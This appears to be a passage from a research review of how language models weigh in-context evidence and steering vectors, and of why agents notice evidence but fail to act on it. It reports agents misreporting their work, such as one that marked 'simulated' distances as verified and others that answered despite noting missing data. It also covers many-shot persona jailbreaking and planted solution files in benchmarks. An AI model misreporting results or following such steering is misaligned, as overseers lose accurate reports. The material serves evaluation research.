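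The simplest form of rebinding also can't explain off-by-one addition. After "1+1=3", the slot that held 2 would hold 3, and after "2+2=5", the slot that held 4 would hold 5. Neither change affects the slot for 6, so "3+3=" would still give 6. To reach 7, a model has to find what the two changes have in common. Swaminathan and colleagues mention a second kind of rebinding that might do this, but leave the details to future work. In this kind, the slots keep their contents and a familiar instruction leads to a different stored operation.

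## How much evidence it takes to change behaviour

The off-by-one circuit shows how examples can change an answer, but it doesn't predict how many are needed. To predict that, some researchers treat the whole model as an observer weighing hypotheses, without analysing its components. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to give a short equation for how likely a model is to adopt a new behaviour, based on the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of any steering vector.

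### Examples as evidence

On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model learns in training many patterns that a text might follow, some more probable than others. Examples in the prompt shift probability towards the patterns that fit them, and the model bases its answer on the updated probabilities. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes the best-known result behind this account, which Xie and colleagues published in 2022. They showed that an ideal predictor learns from its prompt by Bayesian inference if it was trained on text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states. The result depends on several assumptions, including that the processes are different enough to tell apart. It doesn't prove that a model trained on ordinary text treats ordinary prompts this way, so researchers have to test that separately.

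The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. For the postcode agent, the odds that the service had broken started at 1 to 9, and each failure multiplied them by 9. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the natural log of the odds started at −2.2 and each failure added 2.2. The first failure therefore brought the log odds to zero, which is a probability of 50%.

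### The belief-dynamics equation

Bigelow and colleagues apply the same addition to two "concepts", a target behaviour (such as answering questions as a psychopath would) and everything else. The log odds of the target equal b, its log odds before any examples, plus the evidence from the examples. The value of b is negative if the model rarely shows the behaviour unprompted.

To calculate the evidence, they assume that each example lowers the log-likelihood of any concept it contradicts by a fixed amount. All their examples match the target behaviour and contradict the alternative, so the evidence for the target over the alternative should grow in proportion to the number of examples, as it did with the postcode agent's failures.

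Real models learn more slowly than this. Earlier researchers had found that the surprisal of the nth example falls towards a floor, exceeding it by roughly A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding up this excess over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues replace N with this total and write γ for A/(1−α), so the evidence becomes γN^(1−α). γ is the strength of the evidence and α is how steeply it is discounted. Every example counts equally when α is zero, and later examples add less as α approaches 1. This discount comes from observing models, and Bayes' rule doesn't require it.

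For steering, they assume that the network represents a concept as a direction d in its activations. They also assume that a simple classifier could calculate the concept's log odds from how far the activations v extend in that direction:

log odds = k(d·v) + constant

Steering with strength m replaces v with v + m·d. This adds k·m·‖d‖² to the log odds, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Since k and ‖d‖ don't depend on the text, the addition is simply m times a constant, a. Steering therefore has the same effect as changing the starting value b. The full equation is:

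log odds of the new behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The standard logistic function converts log odds into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

(One equation in the paper has an extra minus sign inside this function. Read in the usual way, it would mean that examples make the behaviour less likely, which contradicts the paper's own results.)

The new behaviour becomes more likely than the old one when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

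N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example with b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 1, the log odds without steering are −4 + √N.

| Steering | 0 examples | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| None | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| +1 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Steering of +1 moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 9, and steering of −1 moves it to 25. The effects of examples and steering add up in log odds, so the same steering changes the probability by different amounts depending on the number of examples. Steering of +1 raises the probability by about 3 percentage points with no examples and by 23 with 16 examples. A steering vector that seems harmless when developers test it on a short prompt could therefore have a large effect later in a long conversation.

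The same arithmetic explains why behaviour can look fixed and then change quickly. Without steering, the first four examples raise the log odds of the new answer by 2, and so do the next twelve. But the first four raise its probability by only 10 percentage points, compared with 38 for the next twelve. Someone who recorded only the model's most probable answer would see the old answer at 15 examples and the new one at 17.

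The change is sharper when the model is initially very unlikely to show the behaviour and the evidence is strong. With b = −12 and γ = 3, the crossover is still at 16 examples, but the probability is 0.2% at 4 examples, 5% at 9 and 95% at 25, so a test with only a few examples would give almost no warning of the change. Researchers often plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the later part of the curve and can make the change look more sudden.

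### Personas and flipped labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, yes or no. "Yes" was the persona's answer for half of the statements, so the model couldn't imitate the persona just by agreeing. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. Attackers use long prompts of this kind in many-shot jailbreaking.

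The researchers made each steering vector by contrasting the persona's answers with the opposite answers. They added it at the single layer where it worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For every combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the equation's four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and model.

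To test the equation on new data, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing results. In Llama, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. The other two models gave similar results, though Qwen's crossover correlation was a lower 0.91. In Llama-3.1-70B, the overall correlation was again 0.98, and the model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

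The flipped-label task is closer to off-by-one addition, because the model has to override something it already knows. The researchers gave it sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched. The model needed many more examples than for the personas, but the equation still did well, with a correlation of 0.96. It did less well on traits that models already show readily, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

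### Limits of the equation

These correlations are high partly because the test was fairly easy. Most of the omitted steering strengths lay between others that the researchers had included for the same persona and model. A smooth S-shaped curve can fill such gaps well, whatever mechanism produces it. The equation can't predict how many examples an untested behaviour will need, because someone must first measure enough of that behaviour to fit the constants.

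Fitting averages also hides what happens in a single conversation. If 100 prompts each make the model switch abruptly, but at different points between 5 and 40 examples, the average will still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fits averages better than raw data. An overseer could therefore use it to estimate how often the model will switch in conversations of a given length, but not when it will switch in a particular one.

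The equation also allows only two concepts, and its derivation assumes that steering one concept does not affect others. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger.

The equation fails when steering is very strong. For Llama and the three darkest personas, it held for strengths between about −3 and 3. Beyond some point, the model's answers moved towards 50%, even after many examples. *Why Steering Works* (2026) multiplies the steering term by a decay factor to account for this. The factor stays near one for weak steering and falls once the activations leave the region where the network normally operates. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear steering effect in some models, including phi-4-mini. The vector may not have captured the concept, or those models may not represent it as a single direction.

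Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the network computes Bayes' rule, because other mechanisms could produce the same terms. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified network, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The log odds between two answers therefore change linearly with steering strength, which gives the a·m term without any priors or concepts. Similarly, attention heads that raise the new answer's score a little more with each example could produce the γN^(1−α) term, and function-induction heads might work this way.

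### Order and consistency

Under Bayes' rule, the order of observations shouldn't matter if they are independent and come from a fixed source. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a model could reach different conclusions when the same observations came in a different order, while a standard statistical method gave the same result every time.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that any such effect rules out exact Bayesian prediction. However, a model that shows the effect can still have a total surprisal over a whole sequence close to that of a Bayesian observer. The difference might be negligible for predicting text, but it could change an agent's decision if the most important error message came early in the task.

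*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether models' forecasts drift as they extend a sequence with their own predictions. A Bayesian observer's forecasts may vary, but they shouldn't drift in any direction on average. On coin flips, the models mostly passed this test when the continuations were short and failed when they were longer.

### Whether updates are too small or too large

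In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that language models change their predictions less than Bayes' theorem implies. They measured how far a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" changed the odds a model gave to Jane Austen over Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. They compared this with the change implied by the probabilities the model gave that sentence after each author's name. In the ten models they report in detail, the actual change in log odds was on average 0.30 to 0.48 times the implied change. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem. Some of the shortfall could come from noise in the implied changes, which would flatten the slope of a fitted line. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

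*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 related results one at a time and, after each, gives the probability that the hypothesis is supported. The researchers compared how much the probabilities changed with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. Every model overreacted, and the worst was Qwen3-30B answering without written reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time.

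These findings can both be true because the two groups used different standards. Imran and colleagues compared a model's updates with what its own probabilities implied, while Igoe and colleagues compared them with what the evidence actually justified. A model that overestimates the strength of a weak clue can update less than its own probabilities imply and still update too much. The postcode agent would make this mistake if it treated "no match" as a response that only a broken service returns.

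Igoe and colleagues also showed that training can change the size of updates. After they rewarded Qwen3 for accurate probabilities, the best version needed its updates multiplied by 0.89 to match the outcomes, compared with 0.13 before training. But of the three trained versions, the one with the most accurate forecasts still overreacted strongly and gave the most extra weight to early evidence.

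Several other experiments suggest that the direction of the error depends on the model and the situation:

- Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models 100 flips of a biased coin. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.
- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing experiments overreacted to new data on every dataset and didn't cling to their prior knowledge. The researchers inferred the models' beliefs partly by having another model read their written reasoning.
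- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B made updates of about the right size early in repeated games and smaller ones later.

The result from repeated games resembles the discount in the belief-dynamics equation, where later examples add less. But learning can also slow down because a model forgets. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models' predictions fitted Bayesian updating best if older flips gradually lost their influence. When the evidence reverses, a model that forgets follows the new pattern quickly, while one that gives each new example less weight follows it slowly. Bigelow and colleagues' examples always pointed in one direction, so their results can't show whether the models were forgetting or discounting.

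One model can make both errors on the same question. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then showed it advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma's confidence changed 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Advice that agreed had about the right effect. After disagreeing advice, Gemma switched answers 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when that answer was visible. An agent's transcript usually contains its earlier answers, so experiments that hide them may overestimate how readily the agent will change its behaviour.

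### Equal predictions can rest on unequal evidence

The belief-dynamics equation treats two models with the same log odds as being in the same state, even though the same odds can come from different amounts of evidence. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two coin tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If they started with no view about the coin, both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. After one more head, Bayes' rule moves the first observer to 60% and the second to only 51%.

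In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep track of this difference. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses, such as "48 heads and 16 tails". They then added new tosses and measured how many it took to balance the old evidence. Both versions contain the same information, so each should take 64 new tosses to balance. The list took between 20 and 53 and the summary between 9 and 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

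This matters for agents that compress long transcripts. If the postcode agent replaces 200 rows of results with one line about its success rate, it may make the same next prediction but react differently to the next few failures. Li and colleagues found that this error has no consistent direction, so developers can't correct it with a fixed adjustment.

Writing out the counts first helped three of the open models, which then gave 64 tosses the same weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether the tosses were summarised or listed. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 in both formats. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

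Li and colleagues propose that models estimate the weight of evidence by rereading the text each time, rather than keeping a running count. Their steering experiments support this. They added a steering vector once, at the end of a list of coin tosses, to make the model predict as if it had seen more heads. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B changed their predictions as intended, but 16 new tosses removed most of the effect. In Llama, at most 12% of it remained, compared with 42% for a belief based on real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place, so the new evidence must have removed it. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the steered belief about as well as one based on real tosses. Most of its layers carry information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier text, though it also differs from the other two models in other ways.

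Bigelow and colleagues applied their steering vector the whole time the model processed the examples. Steering this way adds a constant to the log odds, which later evidence can outweigh but not remove. It is therefore reasonable to describe constant steering as a change in the prior, but that description is misleading for a single intervention, whose effect can vanish much faster than a real prior's would.

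The same evidence can also affect a model's predictions and its stated estimates differently. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of coin tosses, it largely followed the proportion of heads in the sequence and almost ignored a statement of the coin's bias. When asked to estimate how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads, it followed the statement and almost ignored the sequence. An agent's stated expectations may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do next.

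## Why agents notice evidence and do not act on it

The gap between what a model states and what it does matters most when an agent already has the evidence it needs. To act on a surprising observation, an agent has to have it in the text it reads, recognise that it is relevant, and change its answer or plan. The postcode agent could fail at any of these steps. It might never retry an address that worked earlier, so nothing in its transcript would point clearly to an outage. It might retry one, get "no match" and carry on without comment. Or it might write that the service seems to have a problem and still mark the next row as misspelt.

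Researchers usually judge whether an agent noticed something by checking whether its written reasoning mentions it. This test is rough because a network's activations can respond to an odd word that its output never mentions, and an agent can mention something without working out what it implies.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents had gone wrong. In 68 of them (72%), a message or tool result contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on the contradiction in only 7 of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued as before. One agent assigned to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Because the study examined only failures, it can't show how often agents catch such problems in time.

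When agents did respond, they usually made a new plan or tried again, but this never fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, as the postcode agent would if it responded to the outage by reformatting the addresses. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that run experiments to reach a diagnosis. They usually find evidence that would distinguish the right diagnosis from a wrong one, but often don't act on it.

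Better searching may not help much. *Taxi* (2026) compared how agents investigate reported security flaws in software, and found that agents that reached opposite verdicts on the same report had investigated it in almost the same way. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order, but one concluded that the software was vulnerable and the other called the report a false alarm. Some agents, but not all, also treated a failed search as evidence. After a search that found nothing, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 36% of the false alarms vulnerable instead of 47%, and they called real flaws vulnerable as often as before.

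### Answers left in plain sight

To test separately whether agents find information and whether they use it, researchers can plant something that should obviously help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three sets of test tasks, a method they call solution injection. For Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are done by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs in public software, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, which has everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as managing email, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

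The researchers counted a solution as found when one of the agent's commands revealed it, for example by listing the folder, and as used when any command referred to it.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the description of the solution command appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model called the command in 0.5%, even though it solved only 43% of the tasks.

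Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore the solutions they find in most runs, even under the best conditions. Their results support this for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but only partly for Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 found the solution in 78.6% of runs and used it in 49.9%. It therefore used the solution in 63% of the runs where it found one, compared with 46% for gpt-oss-120b. The three models tested are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

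### Tools, effort, prompts and training

Adding a file-editing tool made agents less likely to use the solution. gpt-oss-120b used it in 17.4% of SWE-Bench runs with only a command line, and in 11.3% when it also had the editing tool. In a second scaffold (the program that runs the model in a loop and passes it tool results), the rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Yet the editing tool helped agents fix more bugs. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor go straight to editing, a habit from training, whereas agents without one have to look around first.

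Reasoning effort had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found at low effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every level.

Telling gpt-oss-120b to explore and to investigate every file it found also raised its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench, from 23% of runs to 37%. The same prompt gave the best single-attempt score on the original tasks, 44.5% versus 40% for the basic prompt. The main Terminal-Bench results already include this instruction, so agents without it would probably do worse.

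Command A Reasoning solved more AppWorld tasks when trained only on AppWorld than when trained on a broader range of terminal tasks, but it used the planted solution less often. The narrowly trained version solved 44% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained version. Over ten attempts, it used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42%. On SWE-Bench, however, a version trained on software bugs used the solution more often than the version trained on terminal tasks (21% of the time compared with 15%), although this result comes from a single training run.

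Engländer and colleagues think the cause is the training examples. In an expert's transcript, tool results nearly always fit the expert's plan, and the expert rarely stops because something unexpected turned up. A model that imitates these transcripts therefore learns to look for particular information and use that.

### Whether the agents were right to leave the answers alone

An agent might have good reasons not to open or run a file called solution.sh. The file could be a trap, or using it could be cheating. An agent that runs any promising file it finds is also easy to hijack.

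Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents ignored the solutions because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery and classify why they didn't use the solution. It found no case in which an agent expressed suspicion. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases for any model and benchmark. Most often, they didn't mention the solution, as in over 96% of cases on SWE-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the cases but usually made no plan to look at it.

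Two other results are evidence that the agent wasn't deliberately avoiding the solution. The agent used the solution more often when it reasoned for longer. If it had distrusted the file, longer reasoning should have given it more time to decide against using the solution. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, which agents routinely open, gpt-oss-120b used it about as often as before.

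The agents may still have learned in training to leave answer keys alone, because a habit need not appear in written reasoning. A planted solution doesn't contradict anything the agent believes, either. GLM-4.7 could solve 63% of the AppWorld tasks without help, so it often lost nothing by not using the solution command. The experiment is better evidence that agents miss opportunities than that they hold on to mistaken beliefs.

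The agents could use the information. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the solution on Terminal-Bench, researchers asked it whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and its use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% of runs. When the task told it to find and run the solution file, it did so in 95% of runs. But the researchers could time their question only because they knew what the agent had just seen, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

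### Evidence in scientific work

Ignoring a result is harder to excuse in science, where researchers are supposed to use results to choose between hypotheses. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas. Some tasks mostly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, each in two scaffolds.

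The researchers then studied 626 transcripts more closely. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgment, and link them where the text supported it. In 68% of transcripts, some evidence led to nothing further, which the researchers called "evidence non-uptake". Only 26% contained "refutation-driven revision", in which evidence leads the agent to replace a hypothesis. In 71%, the agent never revised a hypothesis.

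The 68% is the share of transcripts with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some unused. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rates of both non-uptake (81%) and revising its hypotheses after a refutation (41%). The corresponding rates for gpt-oss-120b were 35% and 13%. Non-uptake was most common in the procedural tasks, where many results, such as confirmation that a file has been saved, need no discussion.

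The labelling may also have inflated the figure. The model that assigned the labels was instructed to omit a link when in doubt, so evidence that an agent used without saying so would count as unused. Three experts checked 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they were checking links the model had labelled, so their agreement is weak evidence about how many it missed.

The 26% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many transcripts contained a refutation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. A more direct measure is how often a contradiction remained unresolved, which happened in 23% of Claude's transcripts, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of gpt-oss-120b's. These figures still show a weakness, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

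### Changing the evidence

Another approach is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of single cells. The data for each question record how active each gene is in each cell. One question asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1.

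For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. Here it was a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. They then made three altered versions of the data and recalculated the statistic to check each one:

| Version | What the researchers changed | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
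| Original | Nothing relevant | PECAM1 |
| Null | Shuffled the order of cells and genes, and renamed the cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Deleted PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

The same agent worked on every version from scratch, without access to the internet. Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, combines three of the results. If A is the agent's answer, it is the probability that all of these hold:

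- A(original) is correct.
- A(withdrawn) differs from A(original), or the agent states that the data don't support an answer.
- A(reversed) is the answer that the reversed data support.

The agents completed 16 sets of runs on the PECAM1 question, and every set gave the correct answer on the original data. In three sets, the agent reported that the data couldn't support an answer when the evidence was withdrawn, and it switched to PAX7 when the data were reversed. In two, it switched to PAX7 but didn't report the missing evidence. In the other eleven, it answered PECAM1 every time. Accuracy was therefore 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%.

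Claude Opus 5.5 was among the models that kept PECAM1 as their answer after the deletion. It wrote that PECAM1 was not in the dataset's gene list, then chose it anyway as "the only option left".

The results for all 18 questions, in percent, were:

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reported withdrawn evidence | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
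| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni, a biomedical agent using Sonnet 5 | 100 | Not tested | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude models in the first rows averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation explains little of this gap. Their answers on the null version matched those on the original 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs of the original.

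When the evidence was missing, the Claude models reported this in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. That may be reasonable, because the test required them to choose an answer. Reversing the evidence is a better test because the data then support a different option. The models chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer when data was withdrawn, without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter measure that requires agents to report missing data, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

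*From Evidence to Action* (2026) also found that evidence had a substantial but unreliable effect, in this case on agents deciding whether to take an action. When researchers hid a decisive record, the agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still acted about half the time. When researchers altered a record so that it ruled the action out, the agents acted 55 to 70 points less often.

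### Competition from prior knowledge

An agent could fail to follow reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data, or because what it learned in training outweighs them. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. PECAM1, for example, might become "G21386" in both the data and the answer options. The numbers in the data stayed the same, but the Claude models could no longer use what they knew about each gene:

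| Result for the Claude models | With gene names | With codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Score for the original answer after evidence was withdrawn | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The models could therefore analyse the data, but they followed the result much less often when they recognised the genes. In the belief-dynamics equation, hiding the gene names moves the starting value b towards zero and leaves the evidence unchanged. The two GPT models changed in the same way.

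The names may also have affected the agents in other ways, for instance by making the reversed data look suspicious. One comparison doesn't fit a simple account in which prior knowledge competes with evidence. Agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs if they had answered that question correctly without data, and in 57% if they hadn't. If prior knowledge were all that mattered, the first figure should be lower than the second. But this comparison mixes different questions. The experiment with codes is stronger evidence because it changes the names and keeps the questions the same. In the withdrawn version, many agents still reached the original answer by ruling out the other three.

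A model is sometimes right to trust its prior knowledge over the data. One question was about RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells. The researchers had moved its values from rods to cones, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" but still answered "rods". It was right that something was wrong with the data. Suppose the chance that textbooks are wrong about RHO is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that a column is mislabelled is 1 in 100. Either error would explain the strange result, but mislabelling would be about 100 times as likely.

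In research on people's expectations, this would be called immunisation by discrediting the observation. It was justified here, but it still counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy, which measures whether an answer follows the supplied data, not whether it is true.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust such data, but doubt that this explains most of their results. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells. However, when asked to rate how well the data supported their answer, only 13% of agents that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the new evidence. An overseer could therefore learn more from that rating than from the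 answer alone.

### What a single transcript cannot show

Zhang and Li also prove that no one can tell from a single run whether an answer followed the evidence. Suppose two agents produce identical transcripts on the original data, in which each loads the file, compares the four genes and answers PECAM1. If the data were reversed, one would switch to PAX7 and the other would still answer PECAM1. Anyone who sees only the original transcripts has to score the agents equally, although only one agent's answer depends on the data. An evaluator has to change the evidence and run both agents again to tell them apart.

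A transcript can still reveal a failure, for example when an agent admits that it guessed. But a careful-looking analysis doesn't prove that the agent used it to reach its answer. Ríos-García and colleagues' links have the same limit, because they record what agents wrote about their evidence.

Graders can miss that an agent ignored the evidence, even when they see its run on altered data. Zhang and Li gave language models the agents' transcripts and the original answer key, without mentioning that the data might have changed. When one run had followed the reversed evidence and another had ignored it, a Claude judge gave the higher score to the run that followed it only 12% of the time. That rate rose to 83% after the researchers told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough.

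### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to let the agent say that it can't answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. The score for repeating the original answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. With reversed evidence, that score fell only from 30% to 21%, which makes sense because reversed data still support an answer. Letting the postcode agent mark a row "service may be down" would also help, but only if it already suspected an outage.

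Telling agents to investigate also helps, as it did on Terminal-Bench, but training models to investigate without being told has proved difficult. Engländer and colleagues selected training examples in which the agent began by exploring, removed and restored files during a task, and inserted bad steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these methods made agents more likely to use the planted solutions.

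Asking a model to reconsider gives it another chance but no new evidence. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), five models and a group of people answered questions, then reviewed their answers and could change them. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the models' accuracy barely changed, while people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. When the task was to guess a film review's rating out of ten, all five models got worse and people improved. The models' decline was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, so part of the decline came from the original prompt, which invited disagreement.

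The models detected some of their errors. On the mathematical questions, they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones, but often failed to find the right answer. Telling the models whether each answer was right or wrong improved accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points over unaided revision, partly because they stopped changing correct answers. When told an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large found it only about 17% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options.

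Tao and colleagues argue that revision without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer. This holds for an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion the question allows, but not for people or models in general. The people in this experiment improved without any outside information. The result is better understood as a limitation of these models, most of which date from 2024, although the researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-5.2. Unlike the models in this experiment, agents can also get new information from their tools. The postcode agent should learn more by retrying an address that worked earlier than by rereading its own reasoning.

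Explicit belief records are meant to make it harder for an agent to collect evidence and then ignore it. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent a register of hypotheses about crystal structures, each with a probability. The agent could change a probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence was a computed result, it also had to certify that the result was trustworthy. It could declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. The agent refuted one plausible textbook explanation after its probability fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

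The agent with the register changed a belief after new evidence 78% of the time. An agent with the same model but a conventional planning method spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. But this difference is partly a result of the setup, because the register recorded belief changes automatically and the planning agent had no register. Each agent was also run only three times, and the comparison doesn't show whether the register made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

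The agent also judged its own evidence, and it never refuted a hypothesis to which it had given a starting value above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that those hypotheses may have deserved their high starting values, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. If an agent gives prior knowledge more weight than the data, as seems to have happened with the gene names, a register might only attach a number to that preference.

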